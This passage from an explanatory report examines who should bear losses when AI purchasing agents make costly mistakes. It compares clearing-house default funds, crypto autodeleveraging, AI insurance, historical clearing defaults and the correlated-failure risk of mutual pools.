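| C | $50 million | $35 million | $15 million |

The clearing house has $40 million beyond margin, made up of A's $10 million contribution, the clearing house's own $5 million and the other members' $25 million. That is just enough to cover a default by A alone. It would need $62 million to cover defaults by both A and B, and even that would run out if C defaulted as well.

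The answer depends heavily on how bad a crisis someone considers plausible. If every loss in the table were 10% larger, the uncovered loss for A and B would rise 27%, from $62 million to $79 million, because the margin would stay the same and the fund would have to absorb the whole increase.

### Why the clearing house pays before its members

Clearing houses set the margin, and many are companies that earn fees on every trade. Lower margin attracts more trading, so the owners could gain from a decision that puts the members' money at risk. Using the owners' capital before the members' contributions makes this less tempting. If the loss were $80 million instead of $100 million, the clearing house would pay $5 million and the surviving members $5 million. If the members' contributions were used first, the members would pay the full $10 million and the owners nothing.

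The deterrence formula for an operator's bond gives a rough estimate of how much capital a clearing house needs to have at stake. Suppose lowering margin would bring in $400,000 a year in fees but add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a default that uses up the clearing house's capital. With $5 million at stake, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, so lowering margin is profitable. Ignoring damage to their reputation, the owners would need $20 million at stake before it stopped being profitable.

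The capital a clearing house puts at risk is usually small relative to the default fund. The EU requires a clearing house to set aside at least 25% of its minimum capital to cover losses before the members' contributions are used. That minimum depends mostly on the costs and risks of running the business, so the default fund can double while the owners' share hardly changes. EU clearing houses must also hold a smaller second amount of their own capital, which they use after the default fund and before calling on members for more.

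Members want the owners' share to grow with the fund. They argue that they can't set the margin or vote on which products the clearing house accepts, yet they pay most of what a defaulter's own money doesn't cover. Clearing houses reply that members bring the risk and that the owners' capital is there to encourage prudence, which it can do without absorbing large losses. They add that if the owners paid more, members would have less reason to watch each other or to bid for a defaulter's positions at auction. Some clearing houses encourage bidding more directly by using the contributions of members who bid poorly before those of members who bid well.

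Some evidence supports the members. Wenqian Huang and Előd Takáts, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found in 2020 that clearing houses with more of their own capital in this layer had margin models that fell short less often. Other capital showed no such link. This correlation may not be causal, because careful clearing houses may choose to put up more. But it fits the theory, and it suggests that a firm's place in the order of who pays matters as well as its total wealth.

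### When crypto exchanges closed winning positions

In October 2025, several crypto exchanges reached their last layer of loss coverage within hours. These exchanges sell perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders take positions many times larger than their collateral. A trader with $1,000 might hold a $10,000 position. If the price falls 12% before the exchange can sell, the position loses $1,200, and the exchange has to cover the $200 that exceeds the trader's collateral. It uses an insurance fund first. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes other traders' winning positions and uses their gains, which is called autodeleveraging.

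On October 10, 2025, a threat of 100% tariffs on Chinese goods set off a crypto crash. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, while Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counts just over $5 billion. Binance, the largest exchange, drew about $188 million from its insurance fund, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*.

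The best data come from Hyperliquid, an exchange whose records are public. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) finds that the exchange used autodeleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) groups those closures into about 16 rounds, though exchanges had designed the procedure for a single use.

Hyperliquid, like most exchanges, ranks winning traders by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage, then closes the highest-ranked positions first. A trader with a 50% profit and tenfold leverage scores 5, so their position is closed before that of a trader with an 80% profit and twofold leverage, who scores 1.6. Traders keep their collateral, but losing the position can cost them more than having their gains cut by a clearing house. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of bitcoin and has sold $1 million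 of futures as a hedge. If the exchange closes the futures and bitcoin falls another 10%, the trader loses $100,000 that the hedge would have covered. FTI Consulting reports that some of the best-hedged traders lost part or all of their hedges.

Hyperliquid also took more of winning traders' gains than it needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra, who works for the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, estimates the excess at between $45.0 million and $51.7 million. In tests on the same data, the best alternative rule took only about $3 million too much. Critics questioned the benchmark, partly because an exchange can't know in advance what price its forced sales will fetch, so the exact figure is doubtful. But an exchange that seizes gains while prices are moving will probably take too much or too little.

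Traders may leave an exchange that treats its winners this way. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, and some traders blamed the closures. But this is weak evidence, because FTI Consulting found that open positions were down more than 40% across the market by late December. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that BitMEX, which helped popularise the ranking, concluded that the crash hurt professional market makers more than ordinary traders. If so, the last layer took money from the firms that other traders most needed to stay in the market.

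Large crypto platforms in many countries also operate without the capital and liquidity rules that apply to comparable financial firms, according to *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026). Losses reach a last resort much sooner when the layers before it hold little money.

### Loss layers for agents

An agent's mistake usually leaves no winning position that could be cut to cover the loss. The nearest equivalent is the money the agent paid the merchant for the wrong steel, but merchants who had to return payments for goods they delivered correctly would soon refuse to deal with agents. If every other layer ran out, the users would probably have to accept partial compensation.

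Seven parties could pay before that point. The table puts them in a plausible order.

| Loss layer | Control over the risk | Ability to pay | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's deductible | Sets the budget and the instructions | Small losses only | Users didn't build the agent |
| Operator's collateral | Chooses, tests and stops the agent | Up to the amount posted | Locked cash favours large operators |
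| Model provider's share | Can fix faults in the model | Good for the largest firms | Providers can't see what the agent may spend |
| Mutual pool of operators | Can set conditions for joining | Contributions, then further calls | Careful operators pay for careless ones |
| Insurer | Can require tests or refuse cover | Up to the policy limit | Too little data to set a price |
| Reinsurer, which insures insurers | Can set terms for insurers | Large but limited | Many insurers could claim at once |
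| Public backstop | Can regulate all the others | Taxes and borrowing | Taxpayers cover a private business |

As in clearing, parties broadly pay in order of how much control they have over the loss, so the last to pay are those who can do little to prevent it. A $500 deductible gives a user a reason to write clear instructions and check orders, but a much larger one would defeat the purpose of the other layers.

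In the $100 million example, the clearing house pays $5 million and its surviving members pay five times as much. Hua, Peng and colleagues' comparison of several industries is therefore misleading where it lists the clearing house as the party bearing the remaining risk in financial markets. An agent scheme could mislead users in the same way if it advertised its operator or underwriter as the party bearing the risk.

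The model provider's share is the hardest to agree on. Trout and colleagues point out that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how the operator set it up. If providers paid only when the model caused the loss, which might seem fair, every large claim could turn into an argument between the operator and the provider while the user waits.

Charging the provider a small fixed share would avoid most of that argument. Suppose the provider pays $500 of any loss that uses up the operator's $4,000 of collateral, whoever was at fault. If 2% of agents have such a loss each month, the provider pays an average of $10 a month for each agent. A provider whose model runs 100,000 purchasing agents would pay $1 million a month and could save half by halving the failure rate. Providers would object that they were paying for operators' carelessness too, and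 they would probably pass the $10 on to operators. A provider could also ban the use of its model for payments, which would be a serious setback if the ban covered the safest models.

With these figures, the user would pay $500 of a $10,000 theft, the operator $4,000, the provider $500 and the mutual pool $5,000.

### How large would a mutual pool need to be?

None of the 2026 proposals described here gives a rule for sizing a default fund for agents. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave others to decide the fund's size, contributions and order of use. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a shared reserve whose managers can choose its size, and calculates that pooling would reduce idle money by 52% to 77% compared with a separate wallet for each agent. But that reserve is meant to make payments on time, not to cover losses.

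*Axient* (2026), a proposal for trading on the outcome of events with borrowed money, mathematically defines an ordered set of loss layers but lets whoever creates a pool set any layer to zero. Its rule that the system must disclose any loss the layers can't cover "rather than describe the pool as insured" is worth copying.

The largest-member rule can be used to size the pool. Suppose ten operators run 1,000 purchasing agents between them, and each agent could cost the pool $5,000. The largest operator runs 300 agents and the next largest runs 150. An extreme but plausible event would be a thief stealing an operator's credentials and draining all of that operator's agents. To cover the losses if this happened to both of the two largest operators, the pool needs 450 × $5,000, or $2.25 million.

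That averages $2,250 per agent. If locking up a dollar still costs 1 cent a month, the pool costs each agent's operator $22.50 a month. Without a pool, an operator would have to post another $5,000 for each agent, which would cost $50 a month. The pool is cheaper because it is sized on the assumption that fewer than half of the agents will fail together.

That assumption may be wrong if the agents run on the same model. A fault in a model that all ten operators used could cost $5 million, and the pool would pay 45 cents on the dollar. For agents, the "largest member" may therefore be all the operators that rely on the most widely used model, counted as one. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so a pool sized this way would have to cover a large share of its members at once.

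Xu and colleagues assume a 1% chance that a faulty model update costs every customer $50,000. The expected cost is $50 million for 100,000 customers and $5 billion for 10 million. But if the fault happened, 100,000 customers would lose $5 billion in total, and a pool holding only the expected $50 million would cover 1% of the losses. Xu and colleagues conclude that private insurance should cover ordinary harm from agents and that a pooled or public layer should cover shocks of this kind.

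A pool also needs its money at the start. In the simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), premiums come in steadily while claims arrive in concentrated spikes, and the pool works because it saves money between spikes. A new pool has no such savings. With 1,000 agents that each have a serious fault in 2% of months, the pool in this example would pay about 20 claims a month, or $100,000. If it charged $150 per agent each month, it would have $50,000 a month left over and need almost four years to save $2.25 million. Operators would have to pay most of the money in advance, or buy insurance until the pool had grown.

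### What ordinary business insurance covers

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in existing policies that neither include nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. They didn't charge for the risk when they sold these policies, and customers can't be sure that insurers will pay.

Whether liability insurance pays depends partly on whose money the agent lost, because it covers claims that someone else makes against the policyholder. If a manufacturer runs its own agent and the agent buys the wrong steel, nobody has a claim against the manufacturer, so its liability insurance doesn't cover the loss. If an outside operator runs the agent, the manufacturer could claim against the operator, and the operator's professional liability policy might pay. But the policy would normally pay no more than the operator legally owes,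 which the contract may limit to a year's fees.

Crime insurance seems closer to the problem, since it covers theft of the policyholder's own money. But these policies commonly define an employee as a human being, so the section on dishonest employees wouldn't apply to an agent. A section on fraudulent transfers might cover a payment to a thief who tricked the agent, depending on its wording. It wouldn't cover a payment to an honest supplier for something the firm didn't need.

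Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance are among the insurers that filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions.

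General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for a purchasing agent's bad purchase even without the exclusions. Exclusions in professional liability policies are more serious, because they could remove the insurance behind an operator's promise to compensate its users. W. R. Berkley has drafted one that applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI.

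### What the new AI policies cover

Some insurers now sell AI-specific cover, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on separate policies at $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Additions usually have lower limits than the policies they are added to.

Insurance policies differ widely in what triggers a payment. In April 2025, Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims against a company whose AI performs worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This trigger suits a system that gradually gets worse, but it may not help the user of a purchasing agent that works well for a year and then makes one $10,000 mistake. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has added cover for transfers that staff make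 after criminals deceive them with AI-generated voices or video. This is a different risk from an agent's own errors, because the criminals are the ones using the AI.

Policies also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a fault costs 300 of an operator's users $6,000 each, for a total of $1.8 million. The operator's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event. If the fault counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If it counts as 300 events, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies for AI should specify what links related losses, for example whether similar errors from one flawed dataset count as one loss.

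### Can insurance grow to billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues argue that large companies could buy several billion dollars of cover for agents by 2030. Getting from $50 million to even $1 billion would take a 20-fold increase, or roughly a doubling every year for four years. The forecast depends on insurers sharing data on incidents, agreeing on standards and wording, and testing agents before insuring them. Insurers have reasons to keep their data private, and Trout and colleagues themselves say that insurers won't cooperate by default.

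The report discloses that its lead contributor works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the safety standards the report discusses. Demand does appear to exist. In a survey the report cites, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But survey answers don't reliably predict what people will buy, especially when nobody has quoted them a price.

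A larger obstacle is that the same report recommends excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. Insurers have good reason to exclude them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a failure of a shared model clearly violates two of the usual conditions for insurance. The losses aren't independent, because every customer using the model has a claim at the same time, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible total loss. Yet a fault in the model is one of the main risks that users of agents want to insure, so cover worth billions could exist by 2030 and still not protect them against it.

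Trout and colleagues therefore propose other sources of money for the largest losses, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. Its members would have the technical knowledge to judge each other's precautions, and each would lose money if another were careless. But they might find it hard to be strict with one another, and a fall in the value of AI companies could leave them all short of cash just when claims came in.

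The US system for nuclear accidents shows how such layers can be combined. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the owners of all the reactors jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop. The owners pay most of their share only after an accident, much like clearing house members who face further calls for money. Trout and colleagues say the arrangement has earned the government a modest net income, whereas the federal terrorism insurance programme is a subsidy and may have encouraged more risk-taking.

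A public backstop is hard to justify for purchasing agents. If a manufacturer's agent buys the wrong parts, the result is an ordinary business loss, and a promise of public money would give operators less reason to prevent it. Trout and colleagues reserve the government's role mainly for disasters costing more than about $50 billion, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

### Cover for the purchasing agent

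The manufacturer may not need insurance. It can spare $6,000, which was too little for a $10,000 cap when it had to bear the whole loss. The operator's $4,000 of collateral reduces the manufacturer's share of the worst loss to $6,000, so it can now just afford that cap. It couldn't afford a second theft before the operator had replaced the collateral, so the agent shouldn't resume spending until both the collateral and the manufacturer's savings have been restored.

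If the firm wants insurance, it should first get written answers to four questions. Does the policy cover the firm's own losses as well as claims by others? Does it pay when the agent had permission to buy but bought the wrong thing? Does it exclude faults in the underlying model? Is the deductible well below $6,000? A policy with a $10,000 deductible would pay nothing for any one theft from this agent, however high the policy's limit.

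## What do past clearing member defaults show?

Clearing houses rarely use up a defaulting member's collateral, so the layers of protection behind it have rarely been tested. Only three clearing houses failed in the 50 years to 2018, according to *CCP failures* (2018), a note from the Bank for International Settlements. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) compares all three. Three later defaults at clearing houses that survived show more clearly who pays for the losses.

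### Paris sugar, 1974

The Caisse de Liquidation cleared sugar, cocoa and coffee futures in Paris. Sugar prices rose sixfold in the year to November 1974. One member, Nataf, held 9% of all open positions in January and 56% by November, on behalf of about 600 small investors betting that prices would keep rising. The clearing house required initial margin of about 10% of a contract's value. It had no default fund, so only its own capital could cover losses beyond that margin.

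Between November 21 and December 2, the price of sugar fell 21%. Nataf had failed to meet its margin requirements by November 25, but the clearing house let it keep registering trades for another week. By the time the clearing house declared a default, Nataf's initial margin was gone and about half of its clients had defaulted.

The clearing house then persuaded the French commerce minister to close the market. The clearing house's rules allowed it to settle every contract at the average price of the previous 20 trading days if exceptional circumstances stopped trading. At that price, Nataf would not have been in default, and the traders who had bet on a fall would have lost much of their gains. Those traders instead offered to take over Nataf's position at the December 2 price. This would have cost the clearing house less than a third of its capital, but it refused. In June 1975 a court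 ruled the closure unlawful, and the clearing house never reopened.

Bignon and Vuillemey (2017), in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, used archival records to explain why the clearing house behaved this way. A clearing house with little capital can gain by gambling. Suppose it has $10 million of capital, and closing a position today would cost $6 million. If it waits, the price is equally likely to recover, leaving no loss, or to move further and increase the loss to $30 million. The total loss from waiting is $15 million on average. But the owners can't lose more than their $10 million, so their average loss is $5 million, which is less than the $6 million they would lose by closing today.

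### Kuala Lumpur palm oil, 1984

The BIS dates this failure to 1983, but the Reserve Bank of Australia, which cites newspapers from the time, places the defaults in March 1984. A trader named Loo Cheng Ghee began selling palm oil futures in January 1984, after the price had nearly quadrupled in about six months. On February 22 the clearing house asked his broker to restrict its trading, so Loo spread his trades among five other brokers.

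By March he had sold a large amount of palm oil for delivery that month but didn't have it. He had to buy contracts back, which pushed the price up further. On March 12 the exchange invoked emergency powers, 19 days after it first tried to restrain him. All six brokers defaulted over the next two days.

The surviving sources don't make clear how margin worked. Members posted deposits against their own exposures, but there was no shared fund. Trading stopped for a week, and when it resumed the price had more than halved. A year later, trading volume was down by more than 95%. One reported reason for the slow response was that members of the exchange's board held palm oil positions themselves. A government inquiry later found that the main regulator had no powers, so it could not have forced the board to act.

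### Hong Kong share futures, 1987

In October 1987 one trader, Robert Ng, and a few associates held more than half of all bets on a rise in Hong Kong's main share index. Initial margin was about 8% of a contract's value. On Monday, October 19, the index fell 11%. The clearing house called for HK$192 million of extra margin during the day and received all but HK$7 million of it.

That night, US shares fell by more than a fifth. Many clients in Hong Kong abandoned their positions, and members failed to pay HK$108 million of the next HK$382 million due. The separate company that guaranteed the trades had only HK$22.5 million of capital and reserves, according to the Securities and Futures Commission (1988).

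The stock and futures exchanges closed for the rest of the week. Cancelling the futures at a set price was risky because professional traders had sold them to hedge HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion of shares, and might then have dumped those shares. The government instead arranged a HK$2 billion loan to the guarantee company. The government provided half, and the company's shareholders and a group of brokers provided the rest.

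When trading resumed on October 26, the index fell another 33%. Over the following week, the exchange liquidated the positions of 34 members, and the guarantee company drew HK$1.795 billion of the loan, about 80 times its own resources. The Provisional Legislative Council's *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"* (1997) reports that the lenders were repaid with interest by June 1995. Some of the money came from defaulters and some from a levy on futures and stock trading, so stock investors who had never traded futures helped repay the loan.

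The Davison Report, an official inquiry, criticised the division of work among an exchange, a clearing house and a guarantee company for preventing any of them from managing the risk properly. It recommended making the clearing house part of the exchange and backing the guarantee with a fund contributed by members. Proposals for AI agents divide the work similarly, with one firm running the agent, another making the payments and a third covering the losses.

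### Lehman Brothers at LCH, 2008

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it had interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion at LCH in London. The parties to a swap calculate interest on its face value, but the amount at risk was far smaller. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) reports that closing the 66,390 trades used about a third of Lehman's margin, so neither LCH nor its other members lost anything.

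Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced between gains and losses, and the market for swaps was much bigger than the portfolio. LCH could therefore hedge most of the risk first and hold auctions over several weeks. The following year, G20 leaders agreed to make clearing compulsory for standard derivatives of this kind.

A default can cost people money even when the margin is sufficient. Varma (2018), in *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default*, notes that Lehman's bankruptcy examiner complained about the losses from a quick auction held by a different exchange. Those losses fell on Lehman's estate, and therefore on its creditors.

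### HanMag: ruined in 143 seconds

HanMag Securities was a small Korean broker with Won20 billion (about $19 million) of equity. On December 12, 2013, someone setting up its automated trading program entered a zero where the formula needed 365, so the program divided by zero and began trading options at absurd prices. According to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025), the program made 39,000 loss-making trades in 2 minutes and 23 seconds.

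*Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (Song, 2014) puts HanMag's loss at Won46.2 billion, or about $44 million. The firm lost roughly $300,000 a second on average, a rate that would use up its equity in about a minute. The average loss per trade was only about $1,100, so no single trade needed to be large.

HanMag lost this money as it traded, by selling some options for too little and paying too much for others. Hedging or an unhurried auction afterwards could not have recovered it. A margin call could not have helped either, because there was no time to make one.

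HanMag's collateral covered little of the loss. The Korea Exchange, which also runs the clearing house, later won a claim against HanMag for Won41.1 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. If that was everything others had paid on HanMag's behalf, HanMag's own money covered about Won5 billion, or 11% of the loss.

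Accounts differ on who paid the rest. Yoon (2015) writes that the exchange covered it from reserves for emergency settlements. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every member of the derivatives market lost part of its default fund contribution and that the exchange paid nothing. The second account is more convincing because *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review* adds that the members then had to top up the fund. The reserves Yoon describes may have been that fund.

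HanMag also tried to get the money back from the firms on the other side of its trades. Some brokers returned their gains, but a US hedge fund that had made more than 90% of the profit refused. After nine years of litigation, Korea's Supreme Court rejected HanMag's claim against the fund. The fund had traded at prices HanMag offered, much as an honest supplier fills an order that an AI agent should not have placed.

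The exchange first responded with a "kill switch" to stop faulty algorithms, according to Euro2day's *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*. A person would have had to use it very quickly, since a stop after 30 seconds would still have cost HanMag about $9 million, nearly half its equity. In 2014 the exchange added real-time price limits and rules for correcting obvious errors. The price limits are the better protection against a fault like HanMag's because they can reject the first bad order. The manufacturer could similarly block any order priced far above what it last paid for the part.

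### Einar Aas and the Nordic power market

Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader with more than a decade of experience, was the only individual among the 166 members of Nasdaq Clearing's commodities market. In 2016 he paid more tax than anyone else in Norway. In 2018 he had a large bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together.

On Monday, September 10, the gap between them widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. The largest one-day change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), and the margin model was designed to cover about €4. The clearinghouse called for more margin that day. Aas couldn't pay in full, and Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

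His payment record had given little warning. He had met every margin call that week, although the gap had widened on each of the previous five trading days, by €2.65 in total.

### Why the margin was too small

BIS identifies two weaknesses in how Nasdaq Clearing set the margin. The clearing house based the amount on two-day price moves over the previous year, then halved it because German and Nordic prices usually moved together. When the prices moved apart, gains on one side of the bet no longer made up for losses on the other, and the discount left the margin too small.

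Nasdaq Clearing also charged nothing extra for concentration, although Aas held a large share of a shrinking market. According to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), a report by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, the head of a rival clearing house told a conference that her firm's charge for a position of that size would have covered the loss. Her claim may be biased, since she was speaking with hindsight and about a competitor.

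Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, examined the margin model separately. Its *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found deficiencies in the calculation of margin and the size of the default fund, but the regulator closed the case without a penalty because Nasdaq Clearing had begun to fix them.

In November 2018 Nasdaq Clearing discovered a calculation error dating from 2015 and reported it to the regulator. The clearing house had been offsetting contracts in euros against contracts in Swedish kronor without converting them. On one day that month the error made margins about €50 million too low, and €42 million of the shortfall was at a single member. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established any link between the error and the loss on Aas's positions.

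Inadequate margin alone doesn't cause a default. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many other members also had losses greater than their margin at the time. Unlike them, Aas couldn't pay the difference. Nasdaq Clearing's minimum capital requirement depended on a member's category, not on the size of its positions, and staff checked compliance once a year against the member's latest annual report.

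### An auction with four bidders

Nasdaq Clearing invited four members to bid for Aas's positions over the next two days. The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq Clearing paid the first €7 million, or 6%, from its own capital, and the default fund paid the other €107 million. The surviving members had to replace about 68% of their contributions by the following Monday.

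The auction may have made the loss much bigger. The price move was 39% larger than the model allowed for, which *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up* calls a relatively small breach. If the margin exactly covered a €4 move, Aas would have to have posted about €290 million for the 39% overrun to account for the whole €114 million loss. If he had posted €100 million, the overrun would account for only €39 million, and most of the rest would be the cost of selling in a hurry. BIS found no public record of the actual amount, so outsiders can't confidently say how much of the loss came from the auction. Auction costs can be very large. Varma cites a US power default in which the auction produced prices more than six times the portfolio's actual losses, and the clearing house abandoned it.

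The auction didn't dispose of Aas's contracts either. According to Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), Nasdaq Clearing made new contracts with the winning bidder to offset the risk in the old ones. It kept both sets until June 2019, although its margin model assumed it could close most such positions in two to four days. Nasdaq Clearing argued that the new contracts were a perfect hedge. The regulator disagreed because the contracts differed in their terms and payment dates, and because Nasdaq Clearing's own model still required some margin for the combined positions.

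The regulator also found that Nasdaq Clearing had misled members by announcing in September 2018 that it had closed out the portfolio. The regulator issued a warning and fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK300 million. The appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), agreed that the breaches were serious but cut the fine to SEK250 million.

The members eventually got most of their money back. By September 2021, recoveries from Aas and a voluntary relief programme were expected to return about 80% of the initial loss, according to Nasdaq's *Clearing Operations*. That helped members that could wait three years, but a small firm that has just lost its working capital usually can't wait that long.

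Nasdaq Clearing raised margins on bets like Aas's, introduced exposure limits and stopped accepting individuals as members. It also increased the amount of its own capital that absorbs losses before members' contributions do, from about $16 million before the default to $44 million across all its markets by 2021.

### Which causes would an agent share?

The six cases had different causes.

| Case | Size relative to the market | Speed of response | Who paid beyond the defaulter |
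|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 56% of open positions | A week's delay | The clearing house, which failed |
| Kuala Lumpur | Large enough to move the price | 19 days from first restriction to emergency powers | Unclear |
| Hong Kong | Over half of bets on a rise | Extra margin call the same day | A rescue loan, repaid partly by a levy |
| Lehman at LCH | Large, but in a much larger market | Hedged first, then auctioned over weeks | Nobody |
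| HanMag | Small | No time to respond | Other members |
| Aas | Large share of Nordic power | Default declared the next morning | Members 94%, clearing house 6% |

The evidence is strongest for concentration, which appears in four of the six cases. The Lehman case shows that the important measure is a position's size relative to its market. *Central counterparties in crisis* (Cox, Murphy and Budding, 2012) describes another example from New Zealand in 1989, when a trader defaulted on a large short position in government bond futures. A purchasing agent rarely has this problem, because 20 orders a day for ordinary parts won't move their price. The problem can arise if the agent buys custom-cut steel, which may have only one or two possible buyers, or if an agent trades in a small market.

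Loo's move to five other brokers is more relevant to agents. If the manufacturer's agent has a card from one firm, a wallet at another and permission to buy on invoice, a limit on the card does not stop it from spending through the other two. Someone has to add up the exposure across all three.

The clearing houses in Hong Kong and Stockholm both called for extra margin on the day prices jumped and still suffered large losses, so slow calls for collateral may not explain those losses well. HanMag shows a more serious problem for agents, which is that money can be gone before anyone could ask for more collateral. An operator should therefore post collateral before its agent can spend.

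Only the Paris and Kuala Lumpur cases clearly involved a clearing house that held back from acting against a large trader. Operators of agents could be similarly tempted not to stop an agent. Once a fault has cost more than the $4,000 of collateral posted for the manufacturer's agent, the operator may lose nothing more by letting the agent continue, and it might still earn its fee if the job succeeds. The manufacturer should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking the operator.

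Closing out Aas's positions cost more than the model assumed, and an agent's user could easily make the same mistake. The manufacturer assumes that it can stop its agent within 3 hours. If stopping it takes 6, the worst case without a rolling cap doubles from $120,000 to $240,000. At the conference FIA reported on, an executive from the German clearing house Eurex said its first practice auctions had been "really hard". The manufacturer could run its own drill by placing a small unwanted order, then measuring how long staff take to notice it, block the agent and get a refund.

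The evidence is mixed on whether putting owners' capital at risk makes a clearing house careful. HanMag's default cost the exchange nothing, by the more convincing account, and Nasdaq Clearing bore only 6% of the loss from Aas's default, so the owners had little reason to demand more margin. But in Paris, the clearing house's capital was the only layer beyond margin, and it still gambled because that capital was too small compared with the possible loss. An operator whose contract limits its liability to a year's fees is in a similar position. Having a small amount of its own money at stake may encourage it to prevent faults, but not necessarily to stop one that is already expensive.

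### Can six defaults tell us anything about small payments?

Six cases are too few to show how often defaults happen or how much collateral an agent needs. They are also a biased sample, since writers study clearing houses that got into trouble. Nobody has counted how many others allowed a concentrated position to build up and came to no harm. The cases may be unusual events that have little in common with an agent buying office supplies, since most were caused by traders with enormous positions.

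The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that other clearing houses handled sugar futures in 1974 without failing, and that none outside Hong Kong failed in the 1987 crash. The surviving clearing houses faced similar price falls, so the falls alone can't explain why others failed. This supports the view that weak controls mattered, but doesn't show which control mattered most.

A better objection is that clearing members held large positions, while agents make small payments. This largely holds for four of the cases. In Paris, Kuala Lumpur, Hong Kong and Aas, someone held a large position while the price moved against it. A purchasing agent usually loses money by paying for the wrong thing, which is a mistake from the start. Those four cases are therefore useful mainly for what they show about incentives and untested assumptions.

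HanMag is different because thousands of small trades ruined it. Its program made about 270 loss-making trades a second, while the manufacturer's agent places 10 orders an hour and would need more than five months of nonstop work to match HanMag's 39,000. The manufacturer would therefore have far more time to notice a fault, but only if somebody is checking. HanMag and Knight Capital, which failed a year earlier, are good evidence that software can lose more than its owner can afford through transactions that look harmless one at a time. But both firms were using conventional programs in fast markets, so neither case shows how often an AI agent will misread an instruction or pay a false invoice.

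## What if many agents fail at the same time?

A mutual pool works only if most of its members don't fail at once. It therefore protects well against separate accidents but poorly against a common fault, which is a single cause that makes many agents fail together, such as a defect in a shared model.

### A thousand agents, separately and together

Suppose a pool covers 1,000 agents, each belonging to a different firm. Each agent could lose $5,000 beyond its collateral, and has a 1% chance of losing that full amount in any month. On average, 10 agents fail each month and the pool pays $50,000. If the failures are independent, the pool would pay more than $105,000, the cost of 21 failures and about twice the average, in fewer than one month in 1,000.

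Now suppose a defect hits 30% of the agents in the same month. The pool owes 300 × $5,000, or $1.5 million, as much as it owes in 30 average months.

The table shows how much money the pool needs per agent to survive each kind of month.

| Agents in the pool | Average month | Separate failures, worst month in 1,000 | Defect that hits 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 100 | $50 | $250 | $1,500 |
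| 1,000 | $50 | $105 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $66 | $1,500 |

A larger pool makes separate failures much cheaper to cover, but the cost of the defect per agent stays the same.

Clearing houses size their funds to cover defaults by their two largest members. A fund sized that way would hold $10,000 here, which is less than an ordinary month's loss, and it would run out in more than 99% of months. The rule suits a clearing house with a few large members, where two defaults can cause most of the possible loss, but two of 1,000 equal members account for only 0.2% of it.

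### Why adding agents doesn't help

Xu and colleagues give a general formula for the risk that remains in a very large pool. Let q be the chance of a common fault in a month, a the average loss per agent in a normal month, and b the average loss per agent in a month with a common fault. Assume that the agents fail independently within either kind of month.

As agents join, luck matters less and less. In a large enough pool, the loss per agent is almost exactly a in a normal month and b in a common-fault month. Its long-run mean is (1 − q)a + qb. Normal months fall below this mean by q(b − a), and common-fault months exceed it by (1 − q)(b − a). The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean:

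(1 − q) × q²(b − a)² + q × (1 − q)²(b − a)² = q(1 − q)(b − a)²

The number of agents doesn't appear in the result, so no amount of growth removes this variance.

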